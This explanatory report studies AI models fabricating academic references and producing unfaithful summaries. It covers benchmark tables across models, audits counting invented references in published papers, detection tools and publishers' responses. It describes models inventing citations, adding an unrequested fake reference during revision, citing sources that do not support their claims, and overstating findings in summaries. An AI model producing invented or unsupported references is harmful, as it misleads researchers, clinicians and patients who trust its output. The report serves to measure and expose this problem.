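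A program searched four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) for every title, and a person reviewed each close match. A response was "verifiable" if the title belonged to a real paper and at least one identifier led to it. It was a "partial match" if the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, and "fabricated" if no index listed the title. Across all models, 55.4 per cent of responses were fabricated, 30.9 per cent were verifiable and 12.0 per cent were partial matches. In the other 1.7 per cent, the model declined to give a reference.

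The table shows ten of the models, including all five first released in 2026. The last column gives the share of verifiable references with a correct author list.

| Model | Released | Fabricated | Declined | Verifiable | Authors correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50.6% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 55.6% |
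| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| Ministral 3B | December 2025 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Mistral Small | March 2026 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 40.2% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 34.8% | 73.5% |

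The five models from 2026 together fabricated 35.3 per cent of their responses and got every field right in 31.8 per cent. Mistral Small raised the fabrication rate considerably, because it produced about a quarter of the responses and about half of the fabrications. The other four models together fabricated about 24 per cent of their responses.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent, but it answered only about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3 per cent were fabricated, a higher share than for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also gave far fewer verifiable references than Opus 4.6, so it probably declined in many cases where it could have named a real paper. Declining isn't necessarily a fault, because a real but irrelevant paper may be worse than no answer, and Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers suited the passages (a later section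 covers citations that don't support their claims).

A verifiable reference can still get the paper's details wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers about equally often, but Sonnet got every field right in only 19.9 per cent of its responses, against 54.6 per cent for Opus, the best result of any model. Most errors were in the author list. Across all models, verifiable references had the correct journal 97.1 per cent of the time and the correct year 95.8 per cent, but the correct author list only 51.7 per cent. Usually the first author was right and the co-authors were invented.

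The passages may have been harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the reference that the researchers removed was a fabrication they had found in a published paper, a problem the next section covers. Suitable papers may be hard to find for the points in those passages. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrications and generally invented new ones.

The test also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models. Judging by their results on AA-Omniscience, they would probably invent fewer references, though Gemini 4 might do so mainly by declining to answer.

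Xu and colleagues found a similar spread in computer science. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields and extracted about 332,000 references. The share whose titles matched no real title ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. For GPT-5, it was 50.9 per cent.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was also in the biomedical test, where it fabricated 43.9 per cent of its references, about three times the 14.2 per cent that Xu and colleagues found. The two tests differed in task as well as subject. A model that can choose any paper related to a field can keep to famous ones, whereas filling a gap in a particular passage needs a particular kind of paper. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, more than half of DeepSeek's valid references were titles it had already supplied. Each repeat counted as another success, so the invented share of its distinct titles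 would be higher than 14.2 per cent.

### What makes invention more likely

Models reproduce a reference best when its details appear often in their training data. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of this, and asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computing topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). It began to improve markedly at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced the record almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers did, which fits the invented co-authors in the biomedical test. Because invented papers have no citations, the correlation shows which real papers the model tends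 to cite wrongly but only suggests when it will invent one.

New papers are a problem for the same reason. In Xu and colleagues' test, 27.6 per cent of references dated 2000 were invalid, rising to 98.8 per cent of those dated 2025. Small models also do badly. Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer with models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, 0.9 per cent of references from the model with 8 billion parameters were verifiable, compared with 12.9 per cent from the one with 235 billion.

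Strict instructions can also raise the rate. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents produced under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, unsupported claims in the text were the more common fault. The sample is small, and a larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on the kind of requirement.

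Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, collected 17,443 references from four models without search. With a plain request for five references, their program could verify 38.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's and 23.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. When the prompt also required recent publication dates, usually within about five years, those shares fell to 11.9 and 1.9 per cent. The models nearly always obeyed the date limit, but mostly with references that the program couldn't verify. (Not all of these were inventions. In a manual check of 35 that the program had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and the rest remained unclear.)

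Asking for more references had no such consistent effect. When Zhao and colleagues asked for eight references in the form of a survey, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that were verified rose to 47.5 per cent, while the share for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 fell from 9 to 2 per cent. Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent difference. Asking for recent papers therefore seems riskier than asking for many, at least with larger models.

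The required format may affect how often models invent references, because it can leave no room for "I don't know". *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) notes that its own prompt left no such room, since it allowed only structured data and no explanation. Xu and colleagues went further, requiring an exact number of references and forbidding apologies and empty answers. Neither experiment tested a prompt without the restriction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

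### With web search

An early comparison suggested that chatbots could invent far fewer references when they can search for them. For *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians put two requests to six free or widely available tools in August and September 2024. ChatGPT invented 70 per cent of its references. Perplexity, which is built around web search, invented 3 per cent, and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, invented none.

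Xu and colleagues tested the effect of search more directly by running the same models with it on and off. Search made no consistent difference, and GPT-5's share of invalid references rose from 42.5 to 59.0 per cent with search on. But this is weak evidence against search, because they reached the models through an outside service whose search setting may not match the developers' own tools, and they turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time as search.

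ChatGPT-5 did much better in a test of the ordinary product. In February and March 2026, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues asked it 70 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, five times each (*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 2026). Of its 2,736 references, 7.1 per cent were fabricated, a category that included any study missing from PubMed. Only 49.3 per cent were correct in all seven fields checked, and only 8 per cent of responses had an entirely correct list. PubMed numbers were wrong most often, in 37.3 per cent of references. ChatGPT could search the web during the test, but nobody recorded when it did, so it is unclear whether search explains the low fabrication rate.

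Forcing models to search does not guarantee correct details either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference, which should be easier than finding a suitable paper. The models got 83.6 per cent of individual fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of references were entirely correct. The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. The models were probably still relying heavily on their training data, because popularity should have mattered much less if they had simply copied what they found. Some references had an error in only one field, but others had the wrong authors, title and venue, as if the model had substituted a different paper.

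Models with search can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It classed a dead link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. By this measure, between 3 and 13 per cent of links were hallucinated, depending on the system, though some of these pages may once have existed because the archive is incomplete.

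"Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7 per cent of their links overall, against 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for that gap, with a rate of 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing addresses it has visited, though they could not confirm this from outside the company.

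## How many invented references have reached published papers?

Tests of chatbots measure how often models invent references, but authors, reviewers and editors can remove those references before publication. In 2026 two teams measured how many reach papers. One estimated that about 147,000 invented references entered four collections of papers in 2025 alone. The other identified 4,046 in biomedical papers over about three years. Most of the difference probably comes from which references each team checked. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

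### References that match nothing

The larger estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) (a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian in the previous section). They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), which hold preprints that authors post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. The team used a random tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers.

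Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked only the titles of references, as described in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. A program looked up each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1 per cent. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then set aside references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After a second search, 1.54 per cent remained unmatched. The team looked these up in Google Scholar, which sometimes lists a paper only because another paper cites it. A single such citation might also be invented, so the team required at least three before accepting a title on that basis.

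Some of the references left over are real, such as articles in obscure journals or with translated titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as invented. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In their regression, U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one:

U = α + ε(t) + γ(v) + error

Here α is a constant, γ(v) accounts for lasting differences between the journals and other venues cited, and ε(t) is the rise in month t compared with November 2022. The estimated number of invented references in a month is ε(t) times the total number of references in that month. The table shows the results for August 2025 and how the unmatched references are spread across papers.

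| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in share of papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.02 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

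The count for PubMed Central is apparently scaled up from the sample to the whole collection.

The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 is partly a projection. The data stop in August, so Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to estimate the last four months. The four collections together had 12,738 invented references in August. Even without further growth, those four months would add about 51,000, more than a third of the annual total.

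To test the method, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged nonexistent matched the estimate for all four collections, within the margin of error. That margin is up to ten percentage points either way for a sample of 100, so the check rules out a large error in the estimate but not a small one. The method also misses some invented references because it skips any reference without a title (18.2 per cent of all references) and accepts a real title attached to the wrong authors.

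### Which papers contain them

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. As the table shows, papers with a small share of unmatched references became much more common, while papers with at least half unmatched increased far less. SSRN is a partial exception, with a rise of two percentage points in that last group. A journal that looked only for obviously fake bibliographies would therefore miss most of the affected papers.

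Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same month and field. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on the comparison papers. The gap was similar on bioRxiv, wider on SSRN (73 per cent) and narrower in PubMed Central (27 per cent). Rates of invented references were also higher among single authors and small teams, and in computer science and the social sciences.

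By 2025 the less experienced authors had largely caught up in output. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers write many more papers. This is plausible, but many researchers with few papers before 2023 were just starting out, and their output would have grown anyway.

The invented references also tend to name well-known researchers. When the named authors were real people, they had on average 69 per cent more publications than authors in a matched sample of real references. This fits Niimi's finding about frequently cited papers.

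### An audit of references with PubMed numbers

The smaller count comes from a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models, and colleagues. The team started with all 2.47 million papers in the openly licensed part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. These contained 125.6 million references, but according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the team kept only the 97.1 million with a PubMed number.

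Software searched for the references, and a language model separated inventions from harmless differences such as shortened titles. This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) prints 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.)

One paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise from 2025 to 2026 suggests that growth continued after August 2025, as Zhao and colleagues projected. The rate was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers, which is a particular concern because doctors often rely on reviews instead of reading every study. As in the larger audit, most affected papers had few fabricated references, with 91 per cent containing one or two. In one extreme case,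 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

### Why the two counts differ

Both teams examined PubMed Central, but their rates differ widely. *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.14 per 1,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 2.7 per 1,000 for August 2025, nearly 19 times as many, although invented references were presumably rarer then.

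The main reason is almost certainly the PubMed number. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so a reference to it can carry one only if a chatbot invented the number or software attached one from another paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers and PubMed Central add most of the numbers, sometimes matching a fake reference to the wrong paper. If so, most invented references would have no number and would fall into the 23 per cent that Topaz and colleagues excluded.

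This could account for nearly the whole gap. If almost all the invented references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate were among those excluded, about 12 in every 1,000 excluded references would be fake. That rate isn't implausible, because the excluded group contains most of the references with no match in PubMed.

The teams also set different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues aimed to flag only fabricated references, and tested their system on 500 records. According to Practical Neurology, the test estimated precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated) but not recall (the share of all fabrications that the system caught). Their count is therefore better read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate includes references that nobody has individually confirmed as fake, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 could inflate it.

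A third estimate, by journalists at *Nature*, is closer to the larger audit's. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the company Grounded AI ran its checking tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025, sampled across all subjects at five large publishers. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. At least one reference seemed not to exist in 65 of them, the references were genuine in 22, and the result was unclear in 13.

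Sixty-five of the roughly 4,000 publications in the sample, or 1.6 per cent, were found to contain an invalid reference. If that share held for the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain one. The true share in the sample is probably higher, because the tool had flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked. The sample also left out small publishers, which have less money for screening.

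The 1.6 per cent is about seven times the share that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025 (one in 458, or 0.22 per cent), but close to the 1.4-point rise in the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references. The samples and definitions differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it is a reason to trust the larger audit more on the scale of the problem.

Computer science seems to be worse affected. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences. Of the 2025 papers, 2.6 per cent had at least one potentially hallucinated reference, up from about 0.3 per cent in 2024. In an analysis of four other computer science conferences in 2025, the figure was 2 to 6 per cent, but that includes real papers cited under a reworded title. The company GPTZero has reported 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS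 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

### How much is due to AI?

An invented reference looks the same whether a chatbot or a person made it up, so neither audit proves that AI produced any particular one. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI tools, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of fake or poor papers) as possible causes. These overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot.

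The larger audit offers better evidence on cause because it includes data from before ChatGPT and an estimate of AI use. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022. Zhao and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on a tenth of arXiv abstracts and found that fields with more AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The same held for individual papers, and a second way of estimating AI use gave a similar result. Fields that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more inexperienced authors, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both the timing and the pattern across papers.

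Researchers began using chatbots for writing in early 2023, but the steep rise in invented references came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came from later tools that search the web and assemble references automatically. Alternatively, researchers may have trusted the early chatbots less, or used them only to polish prose.

Long before language models existed, people misspelled names in references, got years, journal titles and DOIs wrong, and sometimes cited papers that did not exist. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025), a librarian, traces a nonexistent education paper that many people would assume a chatbot had invented. Papers dated 2019 and 2021 already cited it. Someone probably garbled a real reference and others copied it without looking for the paper. Zhao and colleagues subtract errors of this kind by using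 November 2022 as their baseline. Topaz and colleagues have no data from before 2023, so their lowest figure, one paper in 2,828, may partly reflect human error.

### How an invented reference gets into a paper

A chatbot can add fake references to a paper even when no one asks it for references. In the interview with 林, Topaz describes using one to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that such tools hallucinate and checked all the references, but the chatbot had added an invented one during several rounds of revision. The journal's editor spotted it, which prompted the audit.

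Converting references from one form to another carries a similar risk. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary whose authors had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into references. A PubMed number does not indicate a paper's title or authors, so a model that does not look it up can only guess them.

In another case, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that his work had been cited in an *International Dental Journal* paper about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. The cited title resembled that of a preprint by Cabanac on detecting fabricated papers, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped to identify references, that the team had verified them, and that a "corrupted citation" from one of ChatGPT's suggestions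 had entered the paper during drafting. The journal corrected the paper in March 2026 to cite the real preprint.

Even editors can fail to catch fake references in their own work. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked for an explanation. On 12 November it retracted the editorial because the authors' replies had not resolved its concerns (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026). Nobody has established how the references got there.

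Some cases have had consequences outside the journals. In December 2025 a professor at the University of Hong Kong stepped down as associate dean in a scandal over AI-generated references in a paper on fertility. Zhao and colleagues also cite the US government's 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health as an example of hallucinated content in policy. *Science* reported that officials played down the report's fake citations.

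### What journals and preprint servers catch

Peer review seems to remove few invented references from papers that go on to be published. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. Reviewers mostly judge methods and conclusions, and checking fifty references by hand takes hours.

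Journals may catch more than 15 per cent of invented references, because the figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, and journals may have rejected others because of their references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, turned down a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, says that the tool his company sells flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in publications, but submissions include many papers that journals would reject for other reasons.

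arXiv has no peer review, but moderators screen submissions with the help of software. Among the 30,981 rejected submissions that Zhao and colleagues examined, the rate of invented references reached 2.2 per cent by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were mostly looking for other faults, yet the papers they turned away also had worse references. Even so, an estimated 78.8 per cent of invented references got through.

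A journal's prestige is only a rough guide to how common invented references are in its papers. Among journals in PubMed Central, the top tenth by how often their papers become highly cited had markedly fewer invented references, and the bottom tenth had markedly more. In between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent, with no clear trend. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications were concentrated among large open-access publishers, but would not give figures for individual publishers, because these differ in the number and type of papers they publish.

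### Automatic checks and false alarms

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check every reference by computer before peer review begins. One tool, Grounded AI's Veracity, compares references with databases and the web, and the publisher IOP uses it to screen submissions to all its own journals. Others include CheckIfExist, which is open-source, and bibCheck, which the French research agency CNRS offers its scientists. CiteAudit is free for up to 500 references a day, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

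These tools also flag real references, because journals format references in different ways, databases contain errors and many references have no DOI. The rarer fake references are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. A tool that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of real references would produce about 97,000 false alarms across the 97.1 million references that Topaz and colleagues checked. Even if it also caught all 4,046 fabrications, only about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

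Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the audit, and that the final system reached 91 per cent accuracy. If that means that 91 per cent of the flagged references were fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 are real. The system would then have wrongly flagged about one real reference in 270,000, a far lower rate than that of the tool in the example. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about how the system was designed and validated.

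A flag is more likely to be correct when a journal screens submissions, because fake references are more common there. If five in every 1,000 references were fake, the same tool would produce about five correct flags for each false one. But with 40 references per paper, it would also wrongly flag about one in 25 papers whose references are all real. Editors can accept that if a person checks each flag, but automatic rejection would be unfair to honest authors.

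The organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, combined both steps for 2026. GPTZero's tool screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for checking by hand. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but would not say how many.

Requiring authors to submit the full text of every source they cite would avoid most false alarms, since nobody can supply a paper that does not exist. But it would burden honest authors, and copyright might be an obstacle.

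### Should one fake reference sink a paper?

Publishers had taken no action on more than 98 per cent of the affected papers by the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit in February 2026. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They write that authors take responsibility for the whole paper, and that retractions might make others check their references more carefully.

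David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract a paper depends on the fake reference's role in it. Topaz agrees. He would retract when fake references are central to the conclusions, but prefers a public correction for one or two incidental ones, since many of these are probably honest mistakes. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University have proposed that inventing a reference to support the findings of a literature review should count as fabricating data, a form of research misconduct, because the references are the review's data.

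Resnik and Topaz have the better argument about retraction, because withdrawing a sound clinical trial over a fake reference in the introduction would deprive doctors of good evidence. But Bauchner and Rivara are right that a fake reference is a warning about the rest of the paper. No author opened that source, and an author who skipped one may have skipped others. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often than not reflect wider problems with a paper. A fake reference in a published paper therefore seems to justify checking the whole paper, even if the check leads only to a correction.

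Publishers' rules for submissions vary. Springer Nature says it withdraws any submission found to contain hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and is for the author's institution to judge. arXiv can ban authors, and conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics can reject a paper over fake references without review.

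Penalties for invented references suit submissions better than published papers. Readers lose nothing when a journal rejects a manuscript, and the author can correct it and try another journal. Johnston forbids authors to resubmit to the same journal, which is strict but leaves them that option.

### A thing of the past?

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a list of links, appeared on 28 November 2026 under the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The headline probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which two Stanford researchers published on 2 November. The Russian magazine TechInsider had covered that study four days before the list appeared, under a very similar headline, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский).

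Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder's test, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its references. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still invented references. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models invent no references or almost none.

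This is real progress, but the headline overstates it. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. A fifth of 55 per cent is 11 per cent, so the finding could count as expired even if models still invented one reference in nine. The prompts are also easier than those in the biomedical test, where Claude Opus 4.8 still invented a reference in about 10 per cent of its responses. Newer models may account for some of the difference, but the easier task probably explains part of it.

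Published papers will lag behind the best models because writing and reviewing a paper takes months and many authors use older or cheaper models. The two audits end in August 2025 and February 2026, before the release of the newest models that Queen and Zou tested. If better models are solving the problem, the rate of invented references should start to fall in papers published from late 2026.

Invented references already in print will remain unless journals correct them. Topaz told Retraction Watch that this contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". It may also spread. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of unmatched references already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, and an author who looks one up there could easily think the paper is real.

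## Do AI summaries, notes and citations match their sources?

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. AI summaries of papers and notes of medical consultations can also fail to match their sources. The model has the source in these tasks, so its errors are faithfulness errors or omissions.

In the largest study of clinical notes, fewer than 2 per cent of sentences contained a hallucination. But a note has about 30 sentences, and studies that counted whole notes or summaries found at least one hallucination in 12 to 42 per cent of them.

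### Real sources that do not support the claim

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, describe SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether the sources in a chatbot's medical answer support its statements. It generates questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. It then splits each answer into statements, and GPT-4 checks them against the sources the chatbot cited. A statement passes if at least one source supports it. GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

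Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports the results of the first round, which tested five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30 per cent of its statements had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Its sources fully supported only 30 per cent of its answers to questions based on the Reddit forum. Gemini Pro did worst, with full support for only about 10 per cent of its answers. The four models without search also gave many links that led nowhere, so some of their failures were fabricated references.

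In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Another answer claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the conclusion of the cited source was the opposite.

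These figures measure how often a reader could verify an answer, not how often the advice was wrong. The models tested are also several generations old.

Unsupported citations are harder to catch than invented ones because a search for the title finds a real work. The defibrillator link leads to a genuine page about defibrillators, so to spot the error, a reader has to find the relevant passage and know that the two types need different settings. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A list of links usually shows only that the sources exist, and patients may lack the time, database access or medical knowledge to check the other two.

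The two large audits of published papers checked only for invented references, so they don't measure how many real references fail to support the text that cites them.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper does

A summary can mislead without inventing facts if it drops the limits researchers placed on their results. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. The researchers looked for summaries that turned a finding about the people studied into a claim about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

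One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison and the period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

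The table shows what share of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Twenty per cent of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
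| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A more reliable remedy was to set the temperature to zero, which cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

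Some of the study's headline figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as how many times more common something is. Llama 3.3's odds ratio for broad conclusions was 39, but with a plain request on the medical abstracts, such conclusions were about four and a half times as common in its summaries (89 per cent) as in the abstracts (20 per cent).

The study also measured changes in grammar more than the harm they could cause. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and the study counted a summary saying that it "does not significantly increase" them as an overgeneralisation. Many readers would accept that change. Scientists often write this way too, as Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Generics in science communication*, giving the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The four older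 models turned a description into a recommendation, the change most likely to affect treatment, in only 1.5 to 3 per cent of the summaries they wrote after a plain request. The high percentages are therefore good evidence that models tend to overstate findings, but most of the summaries counted as overgeneralised are probably not dangerous.

### Eighteen hundred summaries of clinical trials

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, July 2026) is a benchmark of a similar task with stricter instructions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the registry records of 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. Each model summarised every trial separately for doctors, for patients, and for insurers and others who pay for care, producing 1,800 summaries in total. Williams prompted the models to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling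 it in.

Human scoring covered only 51 of the summaries. One annotator rated six aspects of faithfulness from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 2.73 for statistical claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Because each score was 1, 2 or 3, an average of 1.55 means that between 23 and 37 of the 51 summaries got a 1 for unsupported claims. The news site NeuronFeed misread the 1.55 as meaning that nearly half of the generated content was unsupported. The score doesn't measure the share of unsupported content, because one unsupported claim may be enough to give a whole summary a 1.

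A small language model scored all 1,800 summaries by estimating whether the trial record implied each sentence. Its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06), so they add very little evidence about this fault, the most common one. The main evidence is one person's reading of 51 summaries. Even so, explicit instructions to stay within the record did not prevent unsupported claims.

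### From errors per sentence to errors per note

AI scribes transcribe a medical consultation and then draft the clinical note from the transcript. *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that drafting the note requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

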